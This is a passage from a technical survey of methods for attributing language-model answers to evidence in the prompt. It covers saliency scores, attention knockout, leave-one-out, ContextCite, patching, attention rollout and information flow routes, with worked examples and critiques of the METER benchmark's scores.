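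*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining layers with a lightweight score based on how consistent attention is across them. The score is higher when attention is steady, so it is less suited to finding the few layers in which the evidence reaches the options.

### Scores that sum to one

METER's tables show signs of one more step. For questions about causes that Qwen3-4B answered correctly, the five values are

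0.1690 + 0.0945 + 0.2508 + 0.4685 + 0.0173 = 1.0001

The METER values are almost certainly shares, with each of the five means divided by their sum. Li and colleagues describe no normalisation, but the five values add up to one, within rounding, in 35 of the paper's 36 columns of such scores. Means over separate groups of links would not generally do so without normalisation. The remaining column, for Llama-3.2-3B's wrong answers to counterfactual questions, adds up to 0.973, perhaps because of a misprint. Wang and colleagues note in a caption that they normalised their own three scores.

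Normalising helps by reducing the difference in scale between confident and unconfident predictions. With only two possible answers, a model's confidence multiplies the gradient of every link by the same factor, 1 − p, which cancels when one score is divided by the total. With five answers, the factor doesn't cancel exactly, but normalising still removes much of the difference.

The disadvantage is that one share can fall just because another rises. Suppose the raw means, in thousandths, are 4 for evidence, 1 for non-evidence, 5 for the question, 9 from option to target and 1 for the rest. The evidence's share is 0.20. If the option-to-target score doubles to 18 and the others stay the same, the evidence's share drops to 0.14. A reader who mistook the shares for raw scores would conclude that the model had used the evidence less. This matters in METER, where the option-to-target share ranges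 from 0.47 to 0.74.

Shares of means are also very different from shares of the total saliency. Multiplying each published value by the number of links in a typical prompt gives a rough conversion:

| Score | Published share of the means | Approximate share of the summed saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to option | 16.9% | 6.3% |
| Non-evidence to option | 9.5% | 23.5% |
| Question to option | 25.1% | 5.9% |
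| Option to target | 46.9% | 0.6% |
| Rest | 1.7% | 63.7% |

The option-to-target score is the highest of the means because it averages only 18 links, all of which end at the position where the loss is computed. The mean for the remaining links looks negligible because it averages more than 53,000 links, most of which probably have very little effect.

The order of normalising and averaging also matters. Suppose there are two layers and only two scores, evidence-to-option and option-to-target. The scores are 0.006 and 0.002 in the first layer, and 0.0001 and 0.0009 in the second. Averaging the raw scores first gives evidence-to-option a share of 68%. Normalising within each layer first gives it shares of 75% and 10%, which average to about 43%. Li and colleagues don't specify which order they used. In a ratio between two values in one column, such as evidence to non-evidence, the common divisor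 cancels only if the averaging came first.

Normalising within each layer also means that a plot will nearly always end with the option-to-target share dominating, even when the target reads mostly from elsewhere. In the last layer, all links into the selected option score zero, which leaves only the option-to-target score and the mean over all other links. The target reads from 321 tokens outside the selected option, but that mean combines those 321 links with more than 52,000 that must be zero. Even if the 321 links scored ten times as high as the links from the option, the option-to-target share would be 94%. Publishing the raw means next to the shares would let readers separate such effects from changes in the model.

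### Links without a score of their own

The target position can read the evidence directly instead of through the selected option. METER has no separate score for this route and counts its links towards the rest. With 30 tokens of evidence, there are only 30 such links among 53,148. If each scored as high as the average option-to-target link, the rest in the column above would rise from 0.0173 to only about 0.0176, before normalising again. The rest can therefore stay low even when the target reads heavily from the evidence. A separate score, S(E→T), would show this and could be calculated from the link scores METER already produces.

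The four options that the model didn't choose are also missing, although they would make a natural control. A high score from the evidence to option B, the model's choice, might mean that the model linked the two, or that the evidence feeds all five options equally, for example because the model compares each of them with the passage. Comparing S(E→O) with the average score from the evidence to the other four options would help distinguish these cases. The comparison should cover many questions with the options in different orders, because a later option can receive information from earlier ones and is closer to the target.

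Leaving out the other options matters most when the model is wrong. Suppose it answers D in the library example. S(E→O) then covers the links from the sentence about the electrical system to the option about budget cuts. A low score is unsurprising because the two are barely related. The model may still have linked that sentence strongly to option B and rejected B for another reason, but those links are counted in the rest. A lower evidence score for wrong answers is therefore only a weak sign that the model neglected the evidence. To support that claim, a study would also need the score from the evidence to the correct option.

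### Scores from attention alone

Some researchers skip the gradient and combine attention weights directly. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, tested two such scores while looking for a way to train models that read long documents in pieces and keep a running memory. For answer tokens i and context tokens j, the scores are

attention mass = the average over i of Σ a(i, j), summed over all j

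top-one attention = the average over i of the largest a(i, j)

Attention mass is the total weight an answer token gives to the context, while top-one attention is the largest single weight. Both use the last layer's weights, averaged over its heads.

Han and colleagues took questions from SQuAD, a set of reading questions based on Wikipedia, and had Gemini 3 Flash write two false versions of each passage that kept the topic, structure and style but changed the facts that supported the answer. They then ranked the three passages by each score. For comparison, they also ranked them by how much each passage raised the log-probability of the correct answer, and by the similarity of text embeddings. The attention weights and log-probabilities came from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the similarities came from three separate embedding models. The researchers averaged one divided by the rank of the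 true passage, so a perfect score is 1, and random ordering would give (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.611.

| Score | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.588 |
| Random ordering | 0.611 |
| Similarity of text embeddings (three models) | 0.714 to 0.727 |
| Top-one attention | 0.792 |
| Gain in the answer's log-probability from adding the passage | 0.977 |

In this test, total attention did no better than chance at telling a supporting passage from a misleading one. This is probably because an answer token gives about the same total attention to each of three passages of similar length and style. Changing a fact may change which token receives the most weight without changing the total. Dividing by length would have helped little, because the passages were similar in length. Total attention may still show whether a model attends to a passage at all.

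The log-probability gain does better partly because of how Han and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that the model supplying the log-probabilities got wrong without the passage and right with the true one, which nearly guarantees a large gain for the true passage. The test also put the attention scores at a disadvantage. The researchers fed in the correct answer and measured attention from its tokens, but a model predicts the first answer token from the position before it. For a one-token answer, both attention scores therefore measure what the model attends to after the answer is already in its input.

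## What does "flow from evidence to answer" mean?

A segment score such as S(E→O) is an average over links, but papers often interpret it as more than that. Li and colleagues treat it as the "dependency strength" of one part of the prompt on another. From low evidence-to-option scores, they also hypothesise that models answer harder questions from the question and their own knowledge, with little use of the evidence. The average, the dependency between segments, and the explanation of how models answer harder questions are three different claims, and each needs its own test.

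| Claim | In the library prompt | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A description of link scores | The links from the evidence to option B have a high mean saliency score | Recompute the score |
| A causal claim about direct links | Without those links, the model would be less likely to answer B | Block the links (attention knockout) |
| A causal claim about the text | Without the sentence about the electrical system, the model would be less likely to answer B | Remove the sentence |

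One of these can be true while the others are false. If the evidence reaches option B through the question tokens, blocking the direct links may not change the answer, even though deleting the sentence does. The score can also be high without any causal effect. For example, two heads may push the answer in opposite directions so that their effects cancel, but the score adds their absolute values.

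A few papers say which claim they are making. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that it uses "information flow" only to mean what its formula computes, not how the model's internal vectors change.

### Blocking the links

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, developed attention knockout to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". For the library prompt, the procedure would be:

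1. Run the prompt normally and record the probability of B, say 0.80.
2. Choose the reading tokens (option B) and the source tokens (the evidence).
3. In every head of a few consecutive layers, set the match between each reading token and each source token to minus infinity before the softmax. This sets the attention weight to zero and rescales the others.
4. Run the rest of the model and record the new probability of B.
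5. Move the window of layers up and repeat.

The result is a curve that shows how much the answer's probability falls when the links are removed at each depth. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the relative change is −60%.

Researchers can also set the weights to zero after the softmax. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent Mamba models, which have no softmax, so they had to block the equivalent of a link by setting one entry of a matrix to zero.

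Geva and colleagues blocked attention in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 (which has 48) and five in GPT-J (which has 28), using about 1,200 sentences per model that the model completed correctly. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music"), the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence ("is owned by") lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. They concluded that the last token first receives information about the relation (here, ownership) and then extracts the answer from the subject.

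Both models are old, but Endy and colleagues found a consistent pattern when they also applied the method to the newer Llama 3 and Mistral. Other findings about specific layers have not carried over. Geva and colleagues concluded that the early feed-forward blocks gather facts about the subject, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the early attention layers contribute more in Qwen-based models.

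Attention is blocked across a window of layers because information can bypass a block in a single layer. If option B attended to the evidence in layer 8, its residual stream already holds the result, and blocking the link in layer 12 doesn't remove it. A wider window reduces this problem but disrupts the model more. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models that Endy and colleagues tested, and those models lost much more accuracy than the larger ones.

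Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compared blocking links in single layers with blocking them in windows of consecutive layers. They studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options without generating text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token in front of it. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name on 66.9% of questions. Blocking the links from names to markers in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16.2%, a fall of 50.7 points. Blocking them in the most effective single layer cut it by 41.2 points, while blocking them in any one of most other layers had very little effect.

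In the same study, Khan and colleagues blocked the markers from reading the text the question was about. They did this in all 28 main layers, yet accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3%. The model must still have used the text, since it can hardly sort a customer's message into "billing" or "technical" without reading it. The other tokens could still read the text, and two further attention layers after the main 28 mix all the tokens together. So a knockout without an effect shows only that the model didn't need the blocked links, and the model may still have used the text through others.

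### Removing the text

Leave-one-out tests the claim about the text more directly by deleting one sentence at a time. Cheng and colleagues keep the question, the options and the answer being explained fixed across deletions. A document with m sentences needs m + 1 runs of the model, so the four sentences about the library need five runs.

The score can be the difference in probability (0.45 in the earlier example) or in log-probability:

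score of sentence s = log P(answer, with the full passage) − log P(answer, without s)

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the logarithmic form, which gives ln 0.80 − ln 0.35 = 0.83 here. Both forms rank the sentences of one prompt in the same order. They can rank sentences from different prompts differently, because the logarithmic form gives a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 the same score as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

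Deleting one sentence at a time doesn't show what happens when two are missing. A complete answer would require testing every combination. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) makes this point about the components of a network, where n components need 2ⁿ runs. Four sentences would need 16 runs, and 98 would need about 3 × 10²⁹.

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, tests a small random sample of the combinations and fits a simple model to the results:

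1. Make a set of shortened passages, each of which keeps every sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each one, compute the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
3. Fit an equation in which each sentence that is present adds a fixed amount:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

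Here v is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if not, b is a constant, and the weights w are the sentences' scores. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights, so most end up at exactly zero. This works well if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common. In one of their examples, 32 shortened versions of a 98-sentence context were enough.

All such methods measure whether the answer depends on the text, which isn't quite the same as whether the model used it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) draws this distinction for its own test, which removes one piece of information and samples new answers. If a sentence only reinforces an answer that the model would have given anyway, the test counts it as having no influence. For example, if a model would choose B from the options alone, removing the sentence about the electrical system may not change its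 answer, even if the model used that sentence.

### When the evidence appears twice

Suppose the library passage also contained the sentence "An inspector confirmed the wiring fault", and the model gives B a probability of 0.80 if the prompt contains either or both of the sentences and 0.35 if it contains neither. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, because deleting one leaves the other in place and the probability stays at 0.80.

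On the scale that ContextCite uses, 0.80 becomes 1.39 and 0.35 becomes −0.62. Among its random passages, the answer scores 1.39 whenever the first sentence is present. When that sentence is absent, the answer scores 1.39 half the time and −0.62 the other half, which averages 0.38. The first sentence therefore gets a weight of 1.39 − 0.38 = 1.0, and so does the second (apart from some shrinkage by LASSO). ContextCite splits the total effect of 2.0 between them.

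The split is more useful than two zeros, but the fitted equation still gets individual cases wrong. It predicts a probability of 0.87 with both sentences and 0.47 with neither, instead of 0.80 and 0.35. This happens because the equation adds a fixed amount for each sentence, so it can't represent a case where either sentence is enough on its own.

Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that takes more computation, also give each sentence 1.0. They average a sentence's effect over every order in which the sentences could be added. Here, whichever sentence is added first gets 2.0 and the other gets zero. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that leave-one-out was reasonable when computation was limited, but less accurate.

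Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) gave vision-language models six document pages, two of which contained the fact they needed. After the researchers masked the region marked as the correct source, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. For 41% to 56% of the questions, masking that region did not change the answer, but removing every copy of the fact did.

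One self-checking method masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if it stays the same. With Qwen2.5-VL, this method would have withheld 86.2% of correct answers when the fact also appeared elsewhere in the input, compared with 15.7% when it did not.

Knockouts have the same weakness. If a researcher blocks the links from one sentence, option B can attend to the other. Researchers can fix both tests by finding all the copies and removing or blocking them together, but paraphrases can be hard to find.

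### Side effects of the tests

The model has probably never seen a prompt with links missing, and deleting a sentence can leave a passage that nobody would write. Some of the change in the answer may then come from this damage rather than from losing the evidence, as probably happened in Ok and Lee's knockout.

Endy and colleagues found that when they stopped the last token of Mamba-1 from using its own input in the last nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to almost 1, however low it had been before. They had no explanation for this. The blocked model may work in a way that the intact model never does, so the result doesn't show that using this input normally hurts the model.

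Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Without the sentence about the electrical system, the passage mentions flickering lights and then says that some residents blamed budget cuts, which are now the only explicit explanation. If the model switches to D, it does so partly because it lost the evidence for B and partly because the argument for D looks stronger. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention replacing the sentence with a placeholder instead, which would leave a visible gap but wouldn't remove this problem.

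Another option is to leave the sentence in place and block all links from it to other tokens in every layer. This hides the text from the rest of the prompt without moving any words, so this knockout tests the claim about the text. But the remaining attention weights still grow, as they do in any knockout applied before the softmax.

Control experiments help separate a real effect from general damage. Khan and colleagues blocked other kinds of links in the same layers, such as those from the question, the text or the other options to the markers. Each of these changed the rate at which the model followed the name by at most 5.9 points, so general damage is unlikely to explain the 50.7-point fall. For the library prompt, a comparable control would block the same number of links from an irrelevant sentence to option B.

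### Copying vectors between two runs

Activation patching is an intervention that can show when information has arrived at a token. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a prompt, for example the original and one in which "electrical" has become "heating". The researcher then copies the internal vectors of chosen tokens from the original run into the altered run, at one layer, and checks how much of the original answer comes back. Khan and colleagues measure this as

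restoration = (patched margin − altered margin) / (original margin − altered margin)

where the margin is the score of the correct option minus that of its strongest competitor. A value of 1 means that the copied vectors repaired the answer completely, and 0 means that they did nothing.

In their experiment, the altered prompt paired the names with the wrong descriptions. Copying in the original vectors of the name tokens restored 0.93 of the margin at layer 12 but only 0.17 at layer 20. Copying in those of the markers restored 0.04 at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 16. So most of the relevant information had moved from the names to the markers by layer 16, and repairing the names after that helped little. This agrees with the knockout results, which place the important links in the same part of the model.

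Patching explains the difference between two particular prompts, so the result depends on which two the researcher picks. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number larger than 41. Earlier researchers compared these with sentences whose first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita argue that the 01 sentences still require the model to compare numbers, since 00 would be a wrong answer. By their measure, the heads that compare numbers were just as important in the 01 sentences as in the original ones, but less important in sentences whose first year ended in 00.

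In the library prompt, changing "electrical" to "heating" would identify the tokens that carry information about which system failed. Patching would miss any part of the model that represents only that something was faulty, because that part would behave the same way in both runs.

### Why a score within one layer is not a route

A saliency score belongs to one link in one layer, but the evidence can reach the answer in several steps. Suppose that the question tokens take 0.6 of their content from the evidence in layer 5. In layer 10, option B takes 0.5 of its content from the question and 0.05 directly from the evidence. If we multiply the shares along each route, we get:

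- direct route: 0.05
- indirect route through the question: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

The evidence provides 0.35 of the option's content, and six-sevenths of that comes through the question. But someone who looks only at layer 10, where the link from the question is strong and the link from the evidence is weak, might conclude that the model answered from the question alone. Blocking the direct links from the evidence to the option would seem to confirm this, because it removes only 0.05 of the option's content.

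METER's scores don't rule out this possibility. The question tokens can attend to all the evidence, so the high question-to-option scores may partly reflect information from the evidence. METER averages the links from the evidence to the question into "the rest", which contains 92% of links.

Averaging over layers also hides the order of the steps. If option B attended to the question in layer 5 and the question attended to the evidence only in layer 10, no evidence could reach option B through the question. Swapping the two layers would make that route possible but leave the three averages unchanged.

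Multiplication works for shares but not for saliency scores, because the gradient in a saliency score already includes the effect of everything that happens to a message later on. The score of a link from the evidence to the question therefore includes the effect of what the question tokens pass on to option B, and multiplying it by the question-to-option score would count the later steps twice.

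For the same reason, saliency scores can give an estimate of the evidence's total effect, if they keep their signs:

estimated rise in the loss without the evidence = −Σ a(i, j) × ∂L/∂a(i, j)

The sum covers all heads, all layers and all links through which a token outside the evidence attends to a token inside it. It is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing all these links at once, whether they lead to the answer directly or through other tokens. The estimate may be poor for such a large change, but it covers the effect of the text as a whole, which S(E→O) does not.

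### Multiplying attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to follow attention across layers. Both start by averaging the attention matrices of a layer's heads into one matrix W. A token also keeps its own vector through the residual stream, so they mix W with the identity matrix I, which stands for a token that reads only itself:

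A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first:

rollout = A(L) × A(L−1) × … × A(1)

Each entry adds up all the routes between two tokens. As in the example above, each route counts as the product of its steps, but every step that uses attention is now also multiplied by 0.5. If we leave out the layers in between, the direct route becomes 0.025, the indirect route becomes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and their sum is 0.10. The indirect route is now three times as strong as the direct one instead of six times, because it is halved twice and the direct route only once.

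The 0.5 is a convention, and the choice of value can determine which route carries more. If tokens kept 0.9 of their own content at each layer, the direct route would carry 0.005 and the indirect route 0.003.

Attention flow, the other method, treats the network as a system of pipes. Each entry of A is the capacity of a pipe, and an algorithm finds the largest amount that can pass from one token to another. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the indirect route carries 0.25, the smaller of 0.3 and 0.25. Adding the direct route brings the total to 0.275, nearly three times the value from rollout.

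Maximum flow treats attention as a system of pipes, where whatever goes into one pipe is no longer available for the others. But attention copies information, so all of a sentence's content can go to ten different tokens without removing anything from the sentence's own vectors. There is therefore no strong reason to expect maximum flow to match what happens in the model, though Abnar and Zuidema found it slightly more reliable than rollout in their small test model.

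Attention flow is also slow. According to Abnar and Zuidema, its computation grows as d²n⁴ for d layers and n tokens, while rollout's grows as dn². For the 340-token prompt in a 36-layer model, that is about 17 trillion operations for attention flow and 4 million for rollout, ignoring constant factors. *AtMan* (2023) therefore ruled out attention flow for large language models.

Both methods need a correction for the causal mask used by the models in this field. Abnar and Zuidema tested encoders, where every token can attend to every other. With a causal mask, later tokens can attend to the first token, but it can attend only to itself, so everything that reaches it stays there. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to every token it can. After two layers, the third token's rollout is 0.32 for the first token and 0.24 for the second, even though it attends to both equally. After 36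 layers, the first token's share is more than 99.99%. Abnar and Zuidema recommend first normalising for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

Rollout and attention flow also leave out the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and the answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout is the same whichever class the researcher wants to explain. In the library prompt, the sentence about the electrical system would get the same score whether the researcher was explaining B or D.

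### Taking the value vectors into account

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the size of the message instead of the attention weight alone. In the notation used earlier, their score for a link is

‖a(i, j) u(j)‖

the length of the projected value vector multiplied by the attention weight. The message (1, 0.5) from the earlier example has a length of 1.12.

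They applied this to BERT, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. BERT gives very large attention weights to the tokens that separate two passages, and earlier researchers had suspected that this was a way of passing on almost no information. The vector lengths supported that explanation. For separator tokens, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so those that received more attention tended to pass on less. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), but their attention weights showed almost no such pattern.

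A message's length doesn't show whether the message matters for the answer. A long message that doesn't affect the choice between B and D scores higher than a short one that determines it, and two long messages in opposite directions can cancel out. The score also covers only one layer, so it doesn't capture indirect routes or what the feed-forward blocks do with the message. It is mainly useful as a better starting point than raw attention for methods that trace those routes.

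### Including the feed-forward blocks

Ferrando and Voita build on this idea. Their method starts from the final vector at the last position and works down through the model. At each point it lists the parts that sum to the vector there, keeps those that contributed enough, and repeats the process for each one. The result is a graph of routes from the prompt to the prediction.

After an attention block, the parts are the token's previous vector and one message per head from each token it read. If a part z belongs to a sum y, its importance is

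proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

divided by the total proximity of all the parts. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part scores highly if it is close to the whole.

Suppose that a token's previous vector is (3, 0), the message from the evidence is (1, 2) and the message from another sentence is (0, −1). The sum is (4, 1), with a size of 5. The distances from the sum are 2, 4 and 6, so the proximities are 3, 1 and 0, and the importances are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With a threshold of 0.04, the route from the evidence stays in the graph. The other sentence drops out, even though it halved the second entry of the vector, because the measure assigns zero importance to a message that mostly opposes the rest.

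The method splits the output of a feed-forward block into two parts, the vector that went in and what the block added. This is more detail than rollout gives, but the method doesn't break down the block's contribution any further. If the block combined something from the evidence with something from the question, the method doesn't show which of the two the contribution depended on. It goes on to trace what made up the input vector.

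The method also treats the attention weights as fixed. The words "Why did the library shut" may matter mainly because they make later tokens attend to words that give a cause. The graph omits this effect because it changes where those tokens attend rather than what the messages contain. A saliency score does include such effects on later layers, at least for small changes.

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with earlier patching results for GPT-2. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their graphs contained most of the heads that patching had found, plus several general-purpose heads that appeared for almost every sentence. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrasting sentences. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods, also notes that the routes tend to be larger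 and more generic than those from patching. However, tracing the routes doesn't require a matched pair of prompts, and it took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for patching.

The threshold applies to each step separately. A route with three steps of 0.05 passes a threshold of 0.04, even though the product of the steps is only 0.000125. The graph is therefore better for finding possible routes than for comparing how much information each one carries.

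| Method | Follows routes across layers? | Uses value vectors? | Covers feed-forward blocks? | Depends on the chosen answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment saliency score | Only onwards from the link, through the gradient | Yes | Through the gradient | Yes |
| Attention rollout | Yes, by multiplying | No | No | No |
| Attention flow | Yes, by maximum flow | No | No | No |
| Value-weighted attention | No | Yes | No | No |
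| Information flow routes | Yes, step by step | Yes | As one undivided part | Only through the final vector |

The same approach can work on whole pieces of text. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an AI agent's action back through a conversation by scoring the sources of the action, then the sources of those sources, and so on. This did better than scoring every earlier piece of text once. The improvement appeared with both attention-based scores and ContextCite, so it came from following the chain rather than from the type of score.

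### Information, but not in bits

None of these methods measures information in Claude Shannon's sense, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. To measure that for the library prompt, a researcher would need many versions of the passage with different causes, and an estimate of how well the vectors at option B can be used to tell which version the model read.

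The scores in this section measure things such as shares of attention, lengths of vectors and changes in the loss, rather than amounts of information. Whether the electrical system was faulty is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, whether the attention from option B to that sentence is 0.05 or 0.6. A saliency score has the same units as the loss and could be converted into bits, but it would still measure how sensitive the answer is to a link, not how much information from the evidence has reached the option's tokens.

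## What have these scores shown about how models choose an answer?

The score's first use on language models concerned prompts that teach a task by example. A prompt of this kind might read:

> Review: A dull, overlong film. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: I laughed all the way through. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: The acting is superb. Sentiment:

The model should continue with "Positive". Wang and colleagues proposed that it reaches this answer in two stages. In the early layers, information flows into the label words of the worked examples ("Negative" and "Positive") from the text before them. In the later layers, that information flows from the label words, which they call anchors, to the target position.

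"Label Words are Anchors" (2023) tested whether label words in a prompt's worked examples collect information from the example text and pass it to the target position, where the model predicts its answer. It used four classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the type of a question, the topic of a news story and the emotion in a dialogue. Each prompt had one worked example per label, and each task had 1,000 test inputs. In the early layers of GPT2-XL, links from the text to the label words had high scores, while links from the label words to the target had low scores. In the later layers, the links from the label words to the target dominated. This is partly because the loss is computed at the target position, so the evidence that label words act as anchors comes mostly from the experiments that followed.

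### Testing the anchors

Wang and colleagues stopped the label words in GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J from attending to any earlier text, in either the first or the last five layers. They measured how often the model still gave the same label ("label loyalty") and how much its five most likely next words overlapped with the original five ("word loyalty"). Blocking attention had a marked effect in the first five layers and almost none in the last five. Blocking randomly chosen non-label words also had little effect.

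The comparison with random words is more informative than the one between early and late layers, because a block in the last five layers of GPT2-XL was unlikely to have much effect. By then the label words have had 43 layers to collect information, and a block in the final layer can't affect the answer at all.

In one example, the early block seems to have made the model lose information about what kind of answer the prompt called for, but not about the story's topic. For a news story labelled "World", the most likely next words were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After the block, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The model still chose "World" from the four permitted labels.

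In the later layers, the attention weights from the target to each label word correlated strongly with the label that the model chose. The measure was AUC-ROC, the probability that a label word gets more attention when the model chooses that label than when it doesn't. It came close to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model could have settled on a label earlier and then attended to the matching word.

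Multiplying these weights by factors learned from four extra labelled examples per class raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. When the extra examples were put in the prompt instead, accuracy fell to 46.9%. So the links from label words to the target can influence the answer, but this doesn't prove that the unmodified model used them to choose its labels.

A compression experiment tested whether the label positions hold what the model learned from the examples. The researchers removed the worked examples and kept only the stored internal vectors of some of their words. The vectors of the label words weren't enough on their own, so the researchers also had to keep those of the formatting words, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:".

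| What remained of the worked examples | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Vectors of the label and formatting words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Vectors of formatting words and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, using the best of 20 random sets | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| The label and formatting words as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |

The vectors did better than the same words given as plain text, so they must contain something from the examples. But the best random set in GPT-J came within about three points of the label words, so other positions can evidently hold much of the same information.

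GPT2-XL was also poor at some of these tasks. It scored 15.4% on the emotion task, where guessing among the four labels would give 25%, so the findings about how it chooses labels partly describe how it makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the blocking and attention tests on the much larger LLaMA-33B, using film reviews with the labels "A" and "B". They found the same pattern, and this model was right 83.0% of the time. This version is closer to a multiple-choice question, since the letters mean nothing until the prompt defines them.

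Zheng and colleagues later qualified this account in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They agree that the information in each example first moves to that example's label position. In some tasks, the vectors at these positions then merge into one that represents the whole task, but they stay separate in categorisation tasks, where a model can work out the rule only by comparing several examples.

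### Three kinds of causal question

METER, published in April 2026, applied the same scores to reading questions. It contains 4,145 passages, each with three questions, so differences between the kinds of question can't come from differences between the passages. The three levels follow the "ladder of causation" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the library passage, they might look like this:

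| Level | Example | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Why did the library shut early last month? | 87.0% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Intervention | What will happen if the city replaces the wiring? | 53.5% | 81.9% | 92.8% |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened if the wiring had failed on a public holiday? | 43.3% | 73.1% | 91.0% |

(The figures for people come from five students who answered questions on 100 of the passages.)

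Li and colleagues took cause-and-effect pairs from four existing datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the questions and options, which annotators then edited. Each question has four wrong options: a statement that contradicts the passage or the question, a statement with no basis in the passage, a reversal of cause and effect, and a true but irrelevant fact from the passage. The type of wrong option a model picks gives some idea of what went wrong. In discovery questions, 55% of Qwen3-4B's wrong choices were irrelevant facts. In the other two levels, unfounded statements were the most common error (39% and 37%), and contradictions made up another 34% of the counterfactual errors.

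From this they concluded that irrelevant details distract models in discovery questions, while in harder questions models drift away from the passage. They then looked for the same two problems inside the model, using 500 items whose evidence they had marked. The scores for Qwen3-4B, averaged over layers, are below. The last row, a ratio calculated from the first two, compares a typical evidence token with a typical token from the rest of the passage.

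| | Discovery, right | Discovery, wrong | Intervention, right | Intervention, wrong | Counterfactual, right | Counterfactual, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to option | 0.1690 | 0.1247 | 0.1144 | 0.0936 | 0.1095 | 0.0988 |
| Non-evidence to option | 0.0945 | 0.1262 | 0.0858 | 0.0858 | 0.0805 | 0.0884 |
| Question to option | 0.2508 | 0.2163 | 0.2657 | 0.2378 | 0.2666 | 0.2281 |
| Option to target | 0.4685 | 0.4941 | 0.5039 | 0.5457 | 0.5071 | 0.5452 |
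| Rest | 0.0173 | 0.0387 | 0.0302 | 0.0371 | 0.0363 | 0.0395 |
| Evidence ÷ non-evidence | 1.79 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

When Qwen3-4B answered a discovery question correctly, the evidence scored 1.8 times as high per token as the rest of the passage. When it answered wrongly, the evidence scored no higher than the rest. In the harder questions, the evidence scored lower, and the gap between right and wrong answers was smaller. The curves for single layers show that the levels differ in the early layers, where the question scores highly at all three levels but the evidence does so only for discovery questions.

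Li and colleagues call the model's reliance on the passage in harder questions negligible, and suggest that this is why it picks unfounded and contradictory options. "Negligible" is too strong. The evidence score for correct intervention answers (0.1144) is only slightly below the one for wrong discovery answers (0.1247), where the model was supposedly reading the passage but getting distracted. When the model answers harder questions correctly, the evidence still scores about a third higher than the rest of the passage.

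### Scores that follow the wording of the option

There is a simpler explanation for the discovery result. When the model is wrong, the option it selects has different text, and more than half of the time that text is an irrelevant fact from the passage. In the library prompt, it could be option A, "The city published a bulletin", whose words match the non-evidence sentence about the bulletin.

So we would expect a lower evidence score and a higher non-evidence score from the text of the option alone. METER can't rule out this explanation because it has no scores for the options the model rejected.

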